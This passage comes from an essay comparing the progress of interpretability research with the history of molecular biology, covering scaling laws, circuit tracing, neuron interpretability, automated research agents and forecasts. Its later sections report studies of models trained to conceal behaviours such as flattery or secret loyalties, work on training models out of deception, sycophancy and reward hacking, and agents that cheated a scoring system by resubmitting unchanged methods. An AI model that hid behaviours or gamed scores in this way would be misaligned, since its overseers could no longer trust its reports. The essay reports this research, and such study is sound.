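| Simplified networks that people can solve exactly | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
| Simple laws that fit measurements | Scaling laws, which relate loss to size | Boyle's law for gases |
| Training settings that researchers can treat separately from the rest | Rules for adjusting the learning rate to the width | Rescaling a problem so that its units drop out |
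| Behaviour that different networks share | Similar internal representations | Unlike materials that behave alike near a phase transition |

A deep linear network has no function f, so its layers only multiply and add. In the smallest example, the network multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and training should bring the product ab to a target s. If a and b start out equal, and u stands for their product, gradient descent with very small steps gives

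du/dt = 2u(s − u)

with time in suitable units. Bacteria that are running out of food follow the same kind of equation. The product barely changes at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Strong patterns in the data, with a large s, come first. Starting from u = 0.01, the product gets halfway to its target almost seven times sooner if s is 10 than if s is 1. Ordinary networks also show plateaus followed by sudden improvements, though nobody uses a deep linear network for anything except studying learning.

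### Moving a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one

The best example of a practical success concerns the learning rate, η. A rate that is too small wastes computing power, and one that is too large makes the loss rise sharply. The best rate changes with the network's width, the number of neurons in a layer. Developers can find it for a small network by trial and error, but each trial on a large language model could cost millions of dollars.

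In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues published rules for carrying the value over. Their main idea comes from comparing two sums. A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n terms, each a weight times an input. Before training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum is only about √n times as large as a typical term. If the weights start at about 1/√n, the sum is about the same size at every width.

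The changes that training makes do not cancel in this way. Adam, a common version of gradient descent, moves each weight by roughly η in the direction that lowers the loss. If raising the neuron's sum would lower the loss, weights with positive inputs go up and weights with negative inputs go down. Every change then pushes the sum the same way, and together they alter it by about

n η |x|

where |x| is the average size of an input. To keep this the same at every width, η has to be proportional to 1/n. A learning rate of 0.01 in a network 256 neurons wide becomes about 0.0003 in one that is 8,192 wide. (This applies to weights between the inner layers. The first layer's inputs do not multiply as the network widens, so its learning rate can stay the same.)

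Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million weights, then used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model.

The derivation shows that the updates will not explode or vanish as a network grows, but it does not prove that the best learning rate for a narrow network is also the best for a wide one after rescaling. Yang and colleagues established that by experiment. In 2024 Katie Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models and found that the assumptions about how well the changes line up often excluded the best rule for scaling the learning rate. Still, the calculation predicts the result of an intervention without any information about what the neurons detect. The closest success in biology is the rule that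 relates a bacterium's ribosomes to its growth rate, which also comes from adding up many similar contributions.

### The exponents nobody can derive

Kleiber's law is a less encouraging precedent, because biologists measured an exponent and then argued for decades about where it came from. Neural networks have a similar problem. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls with its number of weights, N, as

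L = (C/N)^0.076

where C is a constant, provided that there is enough data and training. Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many weights. The law held over several orders of magnitude, and developers have used such laws to plan very expensive training runs.

Nobody can calculate the exponent of 0.076 from the text and the network's design. Theorists can derive exponents for some simplified networks, but not for a realistic language model. In the simplified networks, the exponent depends on how quickly successive patterns in the data decline in importance. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws as one of ten open problems.

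Even the measurements have been hard to interpret. Kaplan's group advised developers to make their models more than five times as large when they had ten times as much computing power. DeepMind researchers concluded in 2022 that about three times as large would be best. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song later traced much of the difference to the smaller models in Kaplan's study and to how his group counted the models' weights. Kleiber's exponent likewise varied with the sizes of the animals biologists measured.

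A theory that did derive the exponent would explain how well a network predicts text on average, but not whether the network can add or how it does so.

### Anatomy and convergent evolution

Olah compares people who look inside networks to early anatomists, who described what they found before they had principles to organise it. He treats distinctive patterns of weights as tissues and specialised parts of a network as something like brain regions. He also compares neurons that respond to unrelated things to pleiotropic genes, which each have several unrelated effects.

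His most important analogy is with convergent evolution. Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately, and separately trained networks often develop the same features. Interpretability researchers call this universality. Every image network Olah had studied contained neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse detail. If most features recur like this, researchers can reuse much of what they learn from one network when they study the next.

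Olah notes that the analogy is loose. Biologists usually mean that two species acquired the same ability, whereas universality concerns internal mechanisms, which differ between owls and gerbils. The evidence from language models is mixed. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that just 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had close counterparts in all the copies. *Signal in the Noise* (2026) is more encouraging. It examined cases where seemingly unrelated features interfere with each other in two small models, and found that interventions based on the cases the two had in common also worked on models with up to 70 billion weights. Networks may therefore share patterns that a comparison of single neurons misses.

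### Tracing a circuit in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues described features and also tried to trace how one leads to another. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer or first worked out that the state was Texas.

To find out, they replaced part of the model with a transcoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder but imitates a computation instead of rebuilding activations. For a single prompt, they also held fixed the model's choices about which earlier words to draw on. The contribution of feature s to the input of feature t is then a simple product,

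aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. They calculated these products for every pair of active features, removed the small ones and grouped similar features together. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas excited features for Texas. These combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

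The diagram describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram on the model itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Biologists had relied on the same kind of evidence when they killed a worm's touch cells and saw that it stopped responding to touch.

Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they saw only a small part of the mechanism. They held fixed which words the model drew on, so they could not explain how it chose them. The worm's wiring diagram also explained one short path much better than the rest of the network.

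### A network as well understood as the lac operon

Some smaller networks have much more complete explanations. Neel Nanda and colleagues published perhaps the best-known one in 2023. They trained a transformer with a single layer to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 12,769 possible questions. The network answered them by turning numbers into angles:

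1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines the two numbers using cos w(a + b) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and a similar formula for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is right.

A single wave would separate the answers poorly, because the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network used five waves, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. Removing these waves ruined the network's performance, while removing all the other frequencies did no harm.

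This work compares well with that on the lac operon, since in both cases researchers identified the parts, described their interaction in a formula and checked it by intervening. Nanda and colleagues could also test their network on every possible question, which no biologist can do with a bacterium. But they did not explain how the neurons approximate the multiplication in the second step. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained this in 2024. Biologists also had to correct the textbook account of the lac operon long after they thought they understood it.

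As with Monod's *E. coli* and elephant, a finding about one network may not hold for another. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that modest changes to the design or settings of such a network can lead it to learn a different algorithm, much as *E. coli* controls its arabinose genes differently from its lactose genes. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three medium-sized language models add using something like the clock method. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path to estimate a sum and another to work out its last digit. The explanation of the small network gave researchers a mechanism to look for in larger ones, but they still had to check whether the larger ones used it.

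### Whether single neurons have single meanings

Circuit tracing relies on features rather than neurons because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with n neurons can represent more than n features if each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, and the directions are nearly at right angles. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 1 per cent in a layer of 10,000 neurons. The features then interfere little as long as few are active at once, but each neuron takes part in many features. Researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to separate the features.

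Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), a long informal essay, rejects most of this explanation. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view, partly with InceptionV1, a network whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He now attributes this to the network's design. When he retrained it with ordinary improvements, without changing its size or data, he judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

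Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If a network superimposes unrelated features because it lacks room, the small versions should have had the most confusing neurons. Instead, their neurons stood for broader categories, so one neuron covered many kinds of car where a larger network had several more specific neurons. The best-known circuit cited for superposition appeared to store a car feature among dog neurons. If it did, a later neuron would recover that feature, but he now thinks none does.

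Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The protein CRP gives his view some support from biology. It activates genes for digesting lactose and arabinose, two apparently separate jobs that are both useful when glucose is scarce.

His figures for language models are less certain:

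| Model | Earlier estimate | Cammarata's estimate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.7% of neurons interpretable (2023) | About 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | None | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained |

The GPT-2 XL figures come from Hindustan Times. A pole is one of the two directions, positive and negative, in which a neuron can be strongly active. With 500 neurons the sampling error is only about four percentage points, so most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as one meaning. Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. He says the percentages change with the threshold for ignoring weak activations, and he prefers not to reduce the matter to one score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) points out that the earlier and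 later figures are not directly comparable.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks the essay's criterion for a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered with a sceptical parable. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky is slightly less pessimistic than before.

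Others doubt that the result matters as much as its admirers claim. In *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate can be right even if Cammarata is right about 90 per cent of the neurons, because labelling a neuron doesn't explain how the network uses it. Similarly, biologists know what most *E. coli* genes produce, but not how most of them are regulated.

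### Measurements since the essay

In November 2026 Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire published stronger evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined a model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero on each run, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If Kaplan's exponent applied to this model, that would be about the same as making it a third smaller. So the weak activations matter somewhat, but the strong ones matter far more, and short descriptions fit the strong ones best. Most neurons had one role, or one that greatly outweighed the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated things.

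They also tested their descriptions by having a separate model use them to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The model was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. That accuracy can still produce many false alarms if the neuron seldom fires. If one passage in 100 activates the neuron, and the model is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron fires, it would raise about five false alarms for every correct detection. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and substitute activations that the model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could repair.

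Other groups have reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that circuits traced through neurons can be as sparse as those traced through the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it was promoting the word "John". In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

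Studies of brains provide some evidence against expecting each neuron to have one job. UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile* describes a study that recorded from 43 areas of the mouse cortex and found that most neurons responded to several kinds of information. Neurons in the primary sensory areas were more specialised. But a neuron that responds to both an object's colour and its shape is not responding to an arbitrary mixture, so the study is stronger evidence against giving neurons simple labels than against Cammarata's account of how neurons acquire their meanings.

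Nanda's objection about combinations is harder to answer. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and the role of a pair may not follow from the roles of its two neurons. The builders of the minimal cell had the same problem with genes. The choice of test material also matters, because a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in unfamiliar situations. One aim of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

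### Are evolved systems legible?

Wentworth had given a more general reason for optimism in a 2019 review of Alon's textbook on biological circuits. Wentworth argued that blind trial and error need not produce a tangle that no human could follow, as many people assume it does. Evolution had repeatedly produced circuits that people can understand, such as those behind chemotaxis. If biology is understandable, trained networks may be too.

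A simulation by Nadav Kashtan and Alon suggests why this might happen. In 2005 they evolved small logic circuits towards a fixed goal and got efficient but tangled designs. When they alternated between two goals that shared the same subtasks, the circuits developed a separate module for each subtask. Language models also have to combine the same skills in many ways, so a similar pressure might act on them, though the simulation does not show this.

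Integral feedback is Wentworth's strongest biological example, because researchers could infer part of the wiring from the behaviour. The weakness of his argument is that it relies on textbook circuits, which are the ones somebody has managed to explain. Much of *E. coli*'s gene regulation remains unexplained, as does part of even the minimal cell.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, draws the opposite lesson from complex systems. In a 2025 essay with Laura Hiscott, he argued that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists do not explain a storm molecule by molecule, and he would similarly rather study and control the patterns of activity that represent large-scale properties such as honesty. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes Olah's similar worry that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable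 dark matter". Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, went further and doubted for fundamental reasons that anyone will ever interpret what happens inside them.

Human height fits Hendrycks's view, since no short description of mechanisms explains the thousands of small genetic effects behind it. Chronic myeloid leukaemia does not fit, because a single faulty enzyme explains it well enough for doctors to treat it. His argument is therefore stronger against explaining a whole network than against explaining one behaviour that has a simple cause.

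### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers have split over how much to attempt. Some pursue ambitious interpretability, which seeks a fairly complete account of how a network computes. Others favor pragmatic interpretability, in which they start with a task, such as detecting deception, and use whatever methods work.

The pragmatic approach gained support as researchers lost their early hope of mapping all of a model's features. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams who mapped the same model got different results, and that features which had looked precise were in fact vague. In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. Later that year the team announced that it was shifting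 towards pragmatic work.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious aim at about the same time. He argued that real understanding is more likely to remain useful as models change than a tool that merely passes current tests. His group tried to make networks easier to understand by training small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark correctly, they isolated small circuits and checked that these were necessary and sufficient. Such models are much less efficient to train and run than ordinary ones.

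Examples from drug discovery support both sides. Lithium works without a settled explanation, imatinib was developed from a known mechanism, and the discovery of ivacaftor needed both approaches.

Cammarata's neurons may be useful in the same mixed way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them as ready-made safety tools. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods Shone and Dunlap tested, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, seem only to hide it. Testing the model's answers alone could have missed this.

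## What set the pace in biology, and how neural networks compare

How much interpretability researchers should attempt depends partly on how long the work will take. The biological cases give a range of durations, but each depends on what one counts as the start and the finish:

| Case | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene to double helix | 1935, the X-ray paper behind the estimate of a gene's size | 1953, Watson and Crick's model | 18 |
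| Double helix to genetic code | 1953, the same model | 1966, a practically complete table of triplets | 13 |
| Haemoglobin | 1937, Perutz begins work | 1960, a rough structure (a near-atomic one followed in 1968) | 23 |
| Lac operon | 1961, Jacob and Monod's model | 2011, Garcia and Phillips's strict test of the repression formula | 50 |
| Worm's nervous system | 1986, the wiring diagram | 2023, signals measured between most pairs of neurons in the head | 37 |

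Some of these endpoints are more demanding than others. The double helix was still only a proposal in 1953. If a proposed model counts as the endpoint, the operon took 20 years, from Monod's thesis in 1941 to the model in 1961. Correctly predicting amounts took another 50 years. The endpoint for the worm is a set of measurements that the wiring diagram still predicts badly.

The choice of starting date matters as much. Working out the genetic code took 13 years from the discovery of the double helix, but only five from the discovery in 1961 that UUU stands for phenylalanine. These are also calendar years rather than years of work on the problem. Most biologists who studied the lac operon after 1961, for example, were not trying to predict amounts.

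### What made some cases fast

Quick experiments save time only if researchers know what to measure and have a way to measure it. Phage researchers usually had a result by the next day, so they lost little time on a bad idea. Researchers studied the lac operon in the same fast-growing bacterium, but half a century passed before anyone strictly tested a formula for the operon's expression.

Sharing a simple organism made results comparable and let people move easily between laboratories. According to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, Élie Wollman came from the Pasteur Institute to work in Delbrück's laboratory, and many American phage researchers later spent time in Paris. Worm researchers also shared one small animal and had its wiring diagram, but they waited 37 years for a broad map of its signals.

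Researchers were waiting partly for instruments. Randi and colleagues needed proteins that make a neuron fire when exposed to light, which biologists first used in worms in 2005. Perutz had crystals and X-rays for 16 years before he used heavy atoms to solve the phase problem. Better instruments weren't enough in drug discovery, where the number of drugs per dollar fell even though sequencing and screening became enormously faster.

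Steady funding kept Perutz's project going through those 16 years. But the drug industry declined despite having plenty of money.

The fastest projects addressed questions with a few definite possible answers. Luria and Delbrück chose between two hypotheses, and Meselson and Stahl chose among three. Rough measurements were enough because the hypotheses predicted such different results. However, the question of which proteins regulate a given *E. coli* gene also has a definite answer, and biologists still don't know it for most of its genes.

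Biologists could reuse each answer about the genetic code. Once they knew what UUU stood for, they knew it for every gene in *E. coli* and nearly every other organism. By contrast, when they find the protein that regulates one gene, they usually learn little about how the next is regulated. Reuse may therefore matter as much as any of the other factors. Interpretability researchers also hope for it when they look for the same circuits in different networks.

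### Experimental access to neural networks

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than any organism. A researcher can change any weight or activation as well as record it, and run the altered network on the same text seconds later. Simon and colleagues add that such experiments are unusually easy to replicate. Luria's cultures differed because mutations occur at random, but someone who trains a small network can save the random starting weights and the order of the examples, then repeat the run exactly. (On some hardware, small rounding differences remain.)

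This access helps researchers correct one another quickly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives an example from small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes addition on a clock. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. By comparison, it took 55 years to explain Monod's two-step growth curve correctly.

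But networks change much faster than organisms do. Delbrück could ask his colleagues to focus on phage T4 because T4 would be practically the same virus a decade later. AI developers release new models every year and often change the design. Most of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey were developed for transformers, and even transformers have changed, with many now using mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each word to a few of many small subnetworks.

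This complicates a common experiment, in which researchers replace one activation and see how the output changes. In a mixture-of-experts model, the replacement may also change which experts later layers use, so it is hard to separate its direct effect from the effect of the new routing. A router that can pick any 8 of 256 experts has about 4 × 10¹⁴ choices in a single layer. Some interpretability methods do carry over to quite different designs, with varying success.

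Cost and secrecy are further obstacles. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of transcoder for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the leading commercial models are far larger. A frontier training run is too expensive to repeat just to test a hypothesis about how a circuit forms. Companies also keep the weights of most leading commercial models private, so outsiders cannot repeat experiments on them.

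Researchers can avoid these problems by sharing an older, smaller model, and many use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But an explanation of GPT-2 may not apply to the models people actually use, which is Monod's question about the elephant. Researchers' questions also tend to lack definite answers. Two researchers may describe the same circuit at different levels of detail, and both descriptions may fit the experiments.

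### AI agents as researchers

Biologists had nothing like today's AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and decide what to try next. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that uses agents to propose hypotheses about a network, test them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and check the results. If agents like these are reliable, researchers could study far more circuits than they could by hand.

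Agents are already good at some parts of the work. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find which of 131,072 sparse autoencoder features best matched a given concept, such as text in Portuguese. The best agent scored 93 out of 100 for finding features that respond to the concept but not to similar texts, such as English passages about Portuguese, compared with 99 for features chosen by experts.

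The agents did much worse when Tan and colleagues amplified the chosen features to see whether the model's output moved towards the concept. An automated judge rated the output from 0 to 4. The best agent's features raised the rating by about 1.3 points more than the controls did, and the experts' features raised it by 2.3. A feature that an agent finds to be correlated with a concept may therefore not be one that the model uses to produce that concept.

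Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small circuits whose workings were already known. The best agent sorted 79 per cent of components correctly into five categories, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common category. Written descriptions were harder, and the best agent scored 0.59 out of 1 on them. The stronger agents usually started with sensible hypotheses, but then planned incomplete tests or wrote code that failed.

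It matters that Khan and colleagues knew the answers and had left out a famous circuit that agents might remember. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that seemed competitive with human experts on six published circuits. But the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the circuits, and it could guess others from superficial clues. The experts' explanations were not fully reliable either. They had described one component as attending to the previous word, but that word received the most attention in only 42 per cent of 150 test passages.

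So far, access to a model's internals has not helped agents much in finding hidden faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to each conceal one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and gave an agent ten guesses at each model's behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. A tool that produced many varied texts for the model to complete raised this to 58 per cent, while sparse autoencoders, which analyse the model's internals, helped little. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

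### Anthropic's August 2026 study

The most impressive results come from a study that did not try to explain how networks work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train other, mostly small models out of ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

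The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closes:

c = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model gave honest answers 40 per cent of the time before training and 85 per cent afterwards, c is 0.75. Chen and colleagues combined the values of c from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve results on even one benchmark scored zero overall. The best method for each fault closed at least 26 per cent of the gap (for sycophancy) and at most 96 per cent (for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

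For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

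This work resembles phenotypic drug discovery, since the agents do not need to know the mechanism. Its half-hour experiments, shared system and clear score are also among the features that made biology fast. But the agents face the problem Scannell and Bosley described in drug screening, where a larger search finds more candidates that do well only on the test. The unseen benchmark reduces this risk but cannot remove it. Chen and colleagues also expect that harder faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment much slower.

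Checking the results may become the main constraint. Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science Blog that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of code changes, and researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that optimisation tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories.

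### How soon researchers expect results

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to solve their ten open problems within a decade, or by about 2036, though they note that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. In April 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay he bet, more cautiously, that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

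The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* presents the five-to-ten-year range as a projection by AI companies. The projection comes from Amodei's essay, so it is not an independent estimate.

Ten years is shorter than every interval in the table, but the forecasts could still be reasonable. Experiments are faster on networks than in biology, and people had studied the theory of deep learning for years before Simon and colleagues drew up their list. Anthropic's 2027 goal may also require less than a full explanation. Protein in the urine, for example, points to kidney damage without showing the cause. But to say that a method detects *most* problems, researchers need some idea of the problems it misses.

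AI progress may leave researchers little time. In 2025 Amodei thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and the Federation of American Scientists cites another 2025 forecast that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2027. On these forecasts, such systems would arrive several years before Amodei's reliable diagnosis. If human-level AI instead arrived in 2045, researchers would have had 20 years from the date of Amodei's essay, nearly as long as Perutz needed for haemoglobin.

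More capable AI might also speed up the research, though views published in 2026 differ on how much. Chen and colleagues think automated work on well-measured faults could soon become practical. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expect human experts to remain involved.

### A success picked in hindsight

Molecular biology may be a misleading guide because people choose it as an example knowing that it succeeded. The table has a related bias because it includes only finished projects. It leaves out unsolved problems such as the exponent in Kleiber's law, which biologists have tried to explain since 1932, and the regulation of most *E. coli* genes. Including such cases would lengthen the typical interval, but nobody can say by how much.

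Delbrück's later career provides a partial test. After leaving phage research, he tried a similar approach with *Phycomyces*, a fungus that bends towards light. From 1965 he organised eight workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, each about two months long, which attracted more than 100 people in all. The leader, the place and much of the strategy were the same as in the phage work, but the *Phycomyces* work produced nothing comparable to the genetic code. Researchers did not identify the gene for the fungus's light receptor until 2006.

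We therefore cannot use the history of molecular biology to estimate how likely a field with quick experiments and a shared system is to mature within 20 or 30 years. The history is better evidence about what delayed particular projects, because we can see what happened when an obstacle disappeared. For example, Perutz had a rough structure of haemoglobin seven years after he solved the phase problem.
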